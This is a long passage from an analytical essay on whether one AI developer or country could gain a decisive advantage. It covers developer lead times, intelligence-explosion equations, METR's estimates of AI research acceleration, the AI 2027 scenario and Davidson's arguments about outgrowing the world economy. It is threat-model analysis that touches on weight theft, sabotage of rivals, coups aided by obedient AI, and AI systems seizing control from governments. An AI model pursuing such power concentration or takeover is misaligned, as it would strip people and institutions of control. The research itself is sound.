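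Two companies separately reached similar results within months of each other, and neither had published anything for the other to copy, which supports Hanson's view. However, the companies do not give dates, so it is unclear how long the first one was alone. They also do not say whether they found the same weaknesses. Both are adding safeguards to their commercial models to stop those models from helping with new attacks, which suggests that the released models may not be very far behind the internal ones.

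In other respects the statement should worry people who rely on small leads for safety. An organisation that alone could read other people's encrypted messages, or forge their digital signatures, would have a considerable advantage over them. For a time, two companies and one government had knowledge of this general kind while everyone else kept using the affected systems. How much power it gave them is unclear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that American agencies published two notices on 2 December that are hard to reconcile. In its own notice, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint notice with two other agencies it found no immediate and widespread threat.

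The advantage should also shrink. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and others who do the same will be protected. The announcement helps rival laboratories by showing that there is something to find, much as the American report on the atomic bomb helped Soviet scientists.

### Hanson's estimate of one year

Hanson's 2008 estimate was about brain emulations, but it has been a very good forecast for AI. The longest lag in the table is 14 months, when Chinese models were furthest behind, and most are under seven months. Even on private tests, open models lag by 8 to 10 months. Adding several months for unreleased models could push some of these lags past a year, but not by much, and there is no sign of a gap that large between the top American developers.

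These leads are also small as capability ratios. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models succeed at half the time, and found that it has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At this rate, a three-month lead lets the leader's models complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's models can. By comparison, even the largest developers would need to become more than a thousand times as productive to match world output.

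But the followers' success has depended on conditions that a leader could change. They have learned from products that the leaders chose to sell and from people who were free to leave the leading developers, and they have needed only a few months to train each new model. Once AI does most of the research, a leader may earn more by keeping its best model for its own use, and AI may advance far more in those few months than it does today.

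## 2025 to 2026: How far automated AI research could stretch a lead

A three-month lead is modest today because a developer can do only so much research in three months. If AI systems did the research, the frontrunner might complete years' worth of work before its rival caught up. Since 2025, most attempts to estimate the number of years have used the equation Shulman wrote down in 2008, with AI systems in place of brain emulations.

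### The 2008 equation with AI researchers

As before, *h* is the developer's hardware, *s* its accumulated software research and *e* the efficiency of its researchers, which now also rises when AI systems become better at research. If e = k·s^r, the stock of research grows at a proportional rate of

(ds/dt)/s = hk·s^(r−1)

On fixed hardware, this rate rises as research accumulates only if *r*, the returns to software research, is above 1. When it is, progress keeps accelerating without new chips, which is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

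Small differences in *r* matter a great deal, because each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The table shows how long they would take if the first took three months.

| r | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times the one before | about 4,500 years |
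| 0.8 | 1.2 times the one before | 6 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times the one before | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times the one before | 8 months |

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill compared this software loop with two slower ones, in which AI also improves chip design or builds more chip factories. The slower loops need suppliers and machines, so many companies and countries would be involved. Only the software loop could run entirely inside one developer's data centres, so it is the most relevant to a takeover by a single project.

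### Where the estimates of r come from

To estimate *r*, researchers need to know how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that software improves about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings, so training a model of the same quality takes a third as much computing each year. If cumulative research effort doubles once a year, *r* is 1.6, but if it doubles twice a year, *r* is only 0.8. These values are on opposite sides of the threshold, and the choice between them depends on what counts as research effort. The computing power used for experiments has grown much faster than the number of researchers, so counting it as effort gives a lower *r*.

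The best data come from narrower fields. Epoch AI's researchers had earlier estimated *r* at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for chess programs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from such evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's paper on how quick and big the explosion would be, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which are the two ends of the table above. A range that wide leaves it largely uncertain whether there would be an explosion at all.

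Davidson and Houlden combined this range with two other uncertain quantities: how much faster research would go as soon as AI systems could do all of it (they used 2 to 32 times), and how far today's software is from the best that physics allows. They made *r* fall as software approached that limit, so no run of the model accelerated forever. They put about a 60% chance on an explosion fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance on it fitting in more than ten.

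These percentages reflect the authors' uncertainty about their inputs and would change if they chose different input ranges. The more likely outcome is much milder than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* summarises Davidson's estimate as most likely three years of progress in one year, and possibly ten years of progress in that time.

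Newer mathematical work makes the extreme cases look harder to reach. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date. The result depends on the *generation time*, which is how long it takes for better AI to improve research and for that research to produce better AI. If each cycle takes at least a month, there are at most twelve cycles in a year, so capability at the end of the year is finite whatever the value of *r*. The generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero to produce the runaway growth that Shulman's equation gives for *r* above 1.

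### Training time, duplicated work and missing chips

Today one round takes months, mainly because of training. A developer with software twice as efficient could train the same model in half the time, but it would normally prefer to use the saving to train a better model. Eth and Davidson thought there might be ways around this delay. A developer can, for instance, keep improving a model after its main training instead of starting again. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that such improvements were worth a further threefold gain each year.

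Duplicated effort is harder to avoid. A million AI researchers with the same training will often have the same idea at the same time, and some will have to wait for others' results. Past data already include some duplication, because the field has always grown by adding people who work in parallel, so discounting *r* for all of it would count some of it twice. But AI companies have never multiplied their research staff a thousandfold in a few months, so we can't tell from the data how bad the duplication would become.

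Freezing hardware would also remove much of what now drives progress. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms and post-training together contribute about a ninefold gain. Measured in doublings, software therefore accounts for roughly three-fifths of the total progress. If software improved ten times faster while hardware stood still, AI would make about six years of ordinary progress in a year.

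Davidson has raised a related worry about *scale-dependent* algorithms, whose benefits appear only in very large training runs. If much of the software progress comes from such algorithms, researchers with a fixed stock of chips may run out of discoveries they can test.

### Can researchers replace computers?

The most serious dispute is about experiments. Developers find out whether an idea works mainly by testing it, which takes hardware. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other research, and only a minority for the final training of models it released. A large number of AI researchers would share the same machines and might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

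Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by a number called the *elasticity of substitution*. At 0, research needs people and computers in fixed proportions, and extra researchers are useless without extra machines. Suppose the two inputs start out equally important and the hardware stays fixed. The standard formula for research output is then

R = (½L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

where *L* is how many times research labour has multiplied and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ).

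| Elasticity | Speed-up from 100 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 2.5 | 35 times | no ceiling |

If the elasticity is below 1, a software intelligence explosion would eventually hit a ceiling, even if *r* were high. If it is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but research speeds up only with the square root of the labour, so *r* would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

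Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025, using data on the staff, computing and progress of four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which would mean that AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. When they changed it to account for useful experiments getting bigger as leading AI models do, the estimate fell to about zero. Both estimates rely on data from the same four companies, which can't settle which one is right.

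People who expect hardware to matter less argue that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, test them on small models, stop failures early and find mistakes in the code before a long run. Others reply that small experiments often mislead, and that AI developers already employ clever people with strong reasons to economise on chips.

By late 2026 there was some evidence from practice. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argued that extra AI labour had already made research about twice as fast without computing power becoming a severe bottleneck. Because the growth of computing power had not sped up, he thought this ruled out the strongest versions of the view that it limits research progress, though it might still become the limit later.

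He is right about an elasticity near zero, but a twofold speed-up is compatible with a fairly low limit on how much faster research can get. At an elasticity of 0.5, 5.7 times the labour would make research 1.7 times faster, and no amount of labour would make it more than twice as fast. The developers were also adding chips throughout, so nobody has yet seen what AI researchers can do with fixed hardware.

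### How much of the research AI does now

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

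OpenAI released more detailed measurements in a November follow-up. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They monitored training runs well but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, or nearly $6 million over a working year. At that price, AI labour is not yet cheap, and it uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

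These results are much less impressive than scores on standard tests, where Kinniment and colleagues found public models improving rapidly at skills that matter for AI research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, measured the difference by the length of the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The lengths extrapolated from test scores were 33 times what OpenAI had measured in its own work and 41 times what Google had measured in its own. Some gap is expected because test tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic way to check the answer. But the gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that infer full automation directly from test scores.

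Judgement seems to be the weak point of automated AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a job its own staff do, and that the staff found none of the designs useful. A developer that automated everything except choosing what to work on would still need its human researchers for that, and rivals could hire them away.

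The best evidence on the overall effect comes from Anthropic, which let METR staff examine its research for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

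The estimate is sensitive to the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and a frontrunner would need to keep its methods for automating research secret to maintain its lead.

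It can be hard for outsiders to learn how much AI is speeding up a company's research. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that the company might plausibly be past that point, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. A rival or government that relied on published statements could misjudge how fast the frontrunner was moving.

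Doubling the overall pace of research is a bigger change than it may sound. In the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa about Anthropic's code output, one reader considered researchers who spend half their time coding and half on other work that AI can't do. Even if AI cut their coding time to zero, they could get at most twice as much useful work done. So to double the pace, AI must either do nearly all the coding or help substantially with the other work.

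The size of a lead depends on whether one developer speeds up more than the others. If the two METR figures are taken at face value, Anthropic moves at 1.9 times the old pace and its rivals at 1.4 times, so it gains about six months of old-pace progress on them in a year. But METR also suggested more mundane explanations for the gap between the figures. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The lags between released models show no sign of widening in this way.

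### A three-month lead at ten times the speed

Suppose the frontrunner is three months ahead when it automates its research, and its AI progress then runs ten times faster than before. (If hardware keeps growing at its usual pace, software would have to improve about 16 times faster for this to happen.) The follower, still moving at the old pace, takes three months to reach the level at which the frontrunner automated its research. In that time, the frontrunner makes progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace.

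If the follower has the same amount of hardware, it now speeds up tenfold too. The gap stays at 30 months of progress at the earlier pace, but the follower covers that in three months, so it is still three months behind. In 2019, Kokotajlo had missed this distinction between a lead in time and a lead in ideas.

A follower with half the frontrunner's hardware does automated research at half the speed, because knowledge in Shulman's equation depends on hardware multiplied by time. The follower's lag therefore grows by one month for every two months it spends in the automated stage. The table also covers followers that steal the frontrunner's best model at the end of month 6 and can run it immediately.

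| Follower | Gap in earlier progress, month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Time lag at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hardware | 30 months | 30 months | 30 months | 3 months |
| Half the hardware | 30 months | 45 months | 75 months | 7.5 months |
| Same hardware, steals the model | 30 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the hardware, steals the model | 30 months | 0 | 30 months | 3 months |

Theft therefore helps a poorly equipped follower only for a while. With half the hardware, it falls another half a month behind each month, and would have to steal again every three months to stay within six weeks of the frontrunner. A follower with plenty of hardware needs to steal only once, and the AI researchers it steals can work out most of what the original developers knew.

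A three-month lead at ten times the speed would amount to 30 months of progress. At the rate METR measured in late 2026, the length of task that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, so 30 months would make it about 320 times as long. A developer that spends $50 billion a year would have to become roughly 2,400 times as productive to match world output. Task length and productivity are different things, so the comparison is loose, but the lead looks large enough to be frightening and still some way short of letting the developer outproduce everyone else. It might be enough for the developer to break into a rival's computers.

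A milder speed-up gives a much smaller advantage. Davidson expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times faster even if the feedback loop never accelerates. A three-month lead would then equal six to nine months of progress at the earlier pace, or AI that can complete tasks about three to six times as long. Ordinary leads between AI companies have sometimes been that large.

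### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such a race month by month. A fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI hardware, and its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. The Chinese government begins to pool its companies' research and chips, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model.

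The scenario includes limits on how much AI labour can speed up research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has AI labour equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. By September it has 300,000 copies of a better model, thinking 50 times as fast as people. Algorithmic progress is then about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a shortage of hardware for experiments holds it back.

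In October DeepCent is two months behind. China's lag has shrunk by two-thirds since mid-2026, but algorithmic progress is now 50 times as fast as it used to be, so two months equals more than eight years of progress at the old speed. At the start of 2026, when AI had made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, six months equaled only nine months at the old speed.

Two months is perhaps too small a gap given the hardware in the story. OpenBrain has about a fifth of the world's total, so DeepCent would have only three-fifths as much even if it got all of China's 12%. DeepCent would then fall about three months behind in the eight months after the theft, by the arithmetic of the last table. It could stay closer by stealing more ideas as well as the weights. The story was plainly not meant for this sort of calculation, but the result shows that its close race depends on continued leaks.

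The frontrunner's lead also doesn't end in victory for its owners. In the ending where neither side slows down, the American and Chinese AI systems bargain and agree on a common successor, which takes control from both governments. In the other ending, OpenBrain gets its competitors' data centres, which gives it half of the world's AI hardware and lets it slow down and build a safer system.

On most measures, progress has so far been somewhat slower than *AI 2027* forecast. Its authors always considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI as good as people at nearly everything, but their median dates were a little later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this to about 75% in July. The scenario's six-month lag for China in mid-2026 is within the range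 that researchers have measured.

METR's assessment then changed the forecasters' minds. In August, before it came out, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now all expect AI systems that could replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put a 35% to 65% chance on AI that could do all office work before 2028.

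This is a large change to base on one company's redacted data, especially when reasonable analyses of the public part range from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold. Naam's comparison also counts against the scenario, which implied that AI could complete tasks more than 100 times as long as those it completes reliably inside OpenAI and Google. Davidson, who used the same METR report, thought full automation was closer than he had believed, but that an accelerating loop afterwards "still could go either way".

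Lifland and colleagues have changed their view of theft less. They think that if an American developer trains such an AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and maybe the weights. The American lead would then depend mostly on which country had more chips.

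## 2025: Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world

A frontrunner might be able to dominate its rivals through economic growth alone, without hacking them, capturing their governments or fighting them. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson asked whether the leading country in AI could grow until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage without having broken any international rules. Davidson left out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it, and he called his conclusions tentative.

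### Growth that speeds up

Under ordinary exponential growth, each country keeps its share of world output if all countries grow at the same rate. If one economy is eight times as large as another and both grow at 3% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all human work. Today a country that builds more factories still needs more people to work in them. With advanced AI, it could spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output. This loop alone would make the economy grow at a fast but constant rate, since twice as many machines make twice as many new machines. The growth rate would rise if the larger economy also did more research, so that each machine produced more.

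A simple way to write this down is to make an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. If *Y* is output and *k* is a constant, the growth rate is kY, and output rises each year by

dY/dt = kY²

Dividing by Y² and integrating from the starting output Y0 gives 1/Y0 − 1/Y = kt, which we can rearrange as

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

As *t* approaches 1/(kY0), the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and output grows toward infinity. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* calls this a "Type II growth explosion". In a Type I explosion, growth also keeps accelerating, but output is finite at every date.

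The larger an economy is at the start, the sooner it diverges. Suppose two economies with outputs of 60 and 40 neither trade with nor copy each other, and the larger one initially grows at 3% a year. The larger one diverges after 33 years and the smaller one after 50.

| Share of the larger economy's time to divergence | Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
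| 0% | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 17 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

By the last row, the larger economy is growing at 300% a year and the smaller one at 6%. Both follow the same curve, and the smaller economy stays 17 years behind throughout, but the capability ratio between them rises from 1.5 to about 50.

Economic output can grow to infinity only in simplified models, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* makes the same point about similar models of AI progress. A real economy needs energy, land and ore, and its machines take time to build. But Davidson's argument does not need infinite growth. He calculated that an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3% a year. If growth later sped up until output doubled every two years, and the leader was still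 14 years ahead, it would be seven doublings ahead and 128 times as large as its rival.

The assumption that bigger economies grow faster is harder to defend. The equation implies that the American economy, which is about eight times as large as the British one, should grow eight times as fast. It does not, largely because British companies can buy American machines and use American ideas. The equation describes countries that do not exchange goods or ideas, and Davidson's main objections concern whether a leader could cut itself off in this way.

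### Trade

If countries trade, their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got the new technology at once and the others traded among themselves, their bloc would have the other three-quarters and would outgrow the United States.

A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Above that level, it could refuse to trade and still pull ahead, so it could demand good terms for any trade it accepted. A country with a quarter of world output would lack this leverage, because its share would shrink towards zero if it refused to trade.

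A narrow majority is a smaller advantage than this suggests. If the two sides start at 51 and 49, the larger one has only 58% of the total after growing tenfold, and 84% after growing a hundredfold. By then it would have to be growing a hundred times as fast as at the start, and it might reach physical limits first.

Davidson thought the United States' lead in AI could raise its share of world output well above half. He compared it with Britain, whose share rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Multiplying the American share of 25% by eight would give an impossible 200%, so he multiplied the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which is now 1 to 3. That gives 8 to 3, or about 73% of world output. The same calculation raises China's share from a fifth to two-thirds.

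The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the dates. Britain had nearly 3% of world output in 1700, before it industrialised, and peaked at about 9% around 1870. Its output relative to everyone else's therefore rose only 3.3-fold. The same rise would take the United States to 52%. A country that starts with 1% also has far more room to multiply its share than one that starts with 25%. The British case is therefore weak evidence that the United States would end up well above half.

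Davidson added that the United States and its allies already have a majority. His figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, which total 50.5%. Without Australia, the bloc would lose its majority. South Korea and Taiwan would add only two or three points.

### Foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out much of what ASML knows before it could make more of those chips.

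Davidson accepted that this would be expensive, but thought a leader might do it anyway. If a complete break in trade cut output to a third everywhere, a country with most of the world's output would still have most of it. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell. If growth was fast enough, the loss would not last long. Output that has fallen to a third must double about 1.6 times to recover, which takes 19 months if it doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week.

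This works only if everyone loses about equally. For example, the leader might start with 60 and the others with 40. If a break cuts the leader's output to a third and the others' to a half, each side is left with 20 and the leader loses its majority. This is quite possible when the others have both ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best chips.

In a discussion with Kokotajlo under the essay, Davidson raised the related problem that ASML could turn down a leader with a six-month advantage and wait to deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a leader with superhuman AI could steal ASML's data, buy the company or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson doubted that hacking would be enough, because these companies keep much of their knowledge offline or in people's heads. He also expected replacing ASML to take many months, even with its suppliers'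 help.

### Copying

Davidson was least sure how to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader. Discovering a technology is harder than adopting it, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. Followers in today's AI industry learn a lot from the leaders' products and announcements. Other countries could also learn from physical products, since a government could hardly stop all of them from getting a new robot and taking it apart.

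The leading country's own companies would profit from selling its technology abroad. If an American company sells an advanced machine to a German one, both gain. But German engineers also learn how the machine works, which reduces America's future share of the world economy, and the seller does not bear that loss. For America to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run.

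Davidson also expected the leader's AI to be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. He imagined German workers using instructions from American AI systems to build better robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. A single AI company might charge enough to keep most of the profit, but if several competed, most of it might go to the German factory owners. If the United States banned foreign sales of AI, Chinese companies could supply those customers instead.

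Davidson concluded that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort, using obedient AI systems to run the government and block trade. He thought it more likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries. American controls on chip exports are a precedent for this. He did not expect most Americans to like the idea of shutting out other democracies.

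Kokotajlo thought secrecy would become much easier once AI did the research. Spies and rivals now learn a lot from the people who work in a field, but the number of people with important knowledge would fall towards zero, and a human spy could not join a research team made up of AI systems. He also expected a developer with much better AI to be hard to hack, and thought it would not be difficult to keep the AI systems themselves from leaking. He thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

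Davidson agreed that there would be less spying and hacking, but he thought rivals learn more from what companies publish and sell than from either, and Kokotajlo's argument barely addresses that. The argument also depends on the developer having its AI systems under control.

They disagreed most about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson accepted that after a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, so German engineers with six-month-old AI might fail to keep up. But he expected software progress to slow eventually, and others would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If the industrial expansion still had years to run, they could catch up in time to share in it. Kokotajlo expected industry to grow so quickly that the leader would already have more than half of the useful economy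 by then.

### Whether the winners would stay together

Bostrom's point about why conspirators hold back also applies to trading blocs. Davidson's version imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, so the 51 may prefer not to start.

Davidson had four answers. The members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might use AI to make an unbreakable promise never to split. If a single country outgrew the world, its government could stop any part of it from breaking away. A shared ideology might also hold a bloc together. Democracies that had united against dictatorships, for example, might reasonably expect that no group of them would later find an equally strong cause for excluding the others. He found the answers about ideology and government power the most convincing.

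Ideology would probably help, though democracies have often fought trade wars with one another. What a government would do depends on who controls it. One reader of the essay asked why people who owned most of the AI would keep supporting the rest of their country. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has helped keep rulers accountable. If machines provided both the revenue and the soldiers, a small group could leave its fellow citizens behind as easily as foreigners.

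### Energy from space

Davidson's other argument is about resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. With enough raw materials, a country that could collect the rest might increase its output about a billionfold.

Taking most of the solar system's energy could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the United States reached 90% of world output because its technology was far ahead. As it approached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and other countries would catch up. But if it had meanwhile taken 90% of the solar system's energy, the others could match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy.

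Expanding into space would make one country dominant only if the first to arrive could take more than its share of the new energy. A country with 60% of world output would keep the same lead if it took 60% of that energy, but would dominate if it took 99%. Davidson did not try to say which was more likely. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but a country that had already outgrown everyone else might ignore it.

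Even a fast-growing economy would need time to use so much energy, because a billionfold increase takes 30 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take 30 years, and other countries could build their own rockets in that time. At one doubling a month, it would take two and a half years.

### One company

At the end of the essay, Davidson considered whether a company could outgrow the world by itself. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, and then keep it by buying up chips, lobbying for helpful regulation or sabotaging its rivals. As AI came to do most of the world's thinking, the company would control nearly all of that work.

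It would also need more physical capital (factories, machines, buildings and so on) than everyone else combined. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and Davidson assumed that the world has four times as much capital, or $400 trillion. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that made more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, after nine months it would have

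$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

This would be more than everyone else had if their capital stayed at $400 trillion. The nine months are the time before a rival catches up in AI.

The size of the target has little effect on the result. Much of the world's capital is houses and offices that a robot economy could do without, but halving the target removes only one doubling. The doubling time matters far more. If it were two months instead of one, the company would have only $23 trillion after nine months.

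Davidson originally bet against monthly doubling because he expected physical capital to double only about once a year when AI first became able to do all human work. He later decided that he should have considered the better AI that would exist after a software intelligence explosion, and he now finds the company's success more plausible, though still unlikely. In the discussion, he suggested that the most likely version starts with $250 billion of capital and a six-month lead. To reach $400 trillion in six months, capital would have to double every 17 days on average.

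His main reason was that the company would have to win before the others caught up in AI. If the others still had more factories when they caught up, they would produce more and learn more from production. Their technology would then improve faster than the company's, and the company would never overtake them. He also expected the government to have strong security reasons to intervene.

### How fast factories could copy themselves

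Davidson and Hadshar estimated the one-year doubling time in earlier work for Forethought. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, has since reached a similar figure by a more careful method. He used American government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and what equipment it needs. From these he calculated how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and everything produced was reinvested.

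In the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder supposed that a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of workers who earn $30 an hour. It would do $720 of work a day and earn back its price in six weeks. But an economy also has to copy the mines, power stations and machine shops behind the robot, which takes much longer. Binder adds the obstacles one at a time.

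| Included in the estimate | Doubling time, factories at wartime intensity | Doubling time, factories that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and chips | 11 months | 7 months |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Plus construction delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Plus some consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

All these figures are based on production methods from 2017. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder let factories use other existing or past methods. They could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to some older techniques that used more workers and less equipment. His central estimate for the doubling time, before allowing for consumption, fell to between four and eight months.

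These long-run rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of robot factories, and Binder expects the transition to one to take several years. Electricity production, for instance, would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second, while the company in Davidson's example has only nine months.

Critics of the one-year estimate point out that mines are slow to open. One wrote that exploration and feasibility studies typically take over a decade, planning and permits nearly two years, and construction more than two and a half. The reply was that an economy can still double every year despite a three-year wait, since it can open eight times as many mines every three years. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even an eightfold increase would be affordable.

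That answer works well if the economy doubles every year but poorly if it doubles every month, because it would then grow about 70 billion times larger in three years. Factories have the same problem. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Since builders use materials gradually, the average delay between using them and finishing the factory is about half that, or nearly three months. If capital doubles every month, the machines starting work today come from materials that the economy set aside when it was about an eighth of its present size. To sustain that growth, each machine would have to produce about eight times as much as it would without the delay.

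Much faster growth would therefore need things that are quick to build as well as cheap. Davidson thinks both AI labour and physical equipment could eventually double within weeks. In a later part of his series, Binder calculated that very light solar panels, made to last only a year, might let energy production double every few weeks. But the panels would need decades of engineering progress, and he thought robots and chips might be slower to reproduce. For the first years after full automation, a doubling time of four months to two years is more credible than one month. Even if its capital doubled every four months, Davidson's company would have less than $5 trillion of capital at the end of its nine months.

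Yearly doubling also makes short leads much less valuable. Binder notes that a two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's production. A three-month lead, about what Raschka measured between open and closed models in December 2026, would give it only 19% more.

The country that leads in AI might not be the one that grows fastest. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to advanced AI but still achieve industrial dominance. Binder's figures lend this some support. Machinery is about 1% of American output but would be 17% of output in his fastest-growing economy, and the share of basic metals would rise more than tenfold. China has about a fifth of world output but makes more than half of the world's steel. A majority of world GDP may therefore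 be the wrong threshold.

Davidson and MacAskill also considered whether a country with twice its rival's GDP could be 30 years ahead in technology, and so able to win a war. The 30-year figure is roughly how long rich economies have taken to double. But by this rule the United States, with about 15 times Russia's output, would be nearly 120 years ahead of it. The rule works only if the extra output comes from better technology. A country that doubled its output by building more factories like those of 2017 would have many more weapons, but they would be no more advanced.

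### Why most economists expect slower growth

Many economists doubt that growth will speed up this much. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of the American economy in which the tasks that still need people, which they call "weak links", hold back total output, much as a shortage of computers might hold back AI research.

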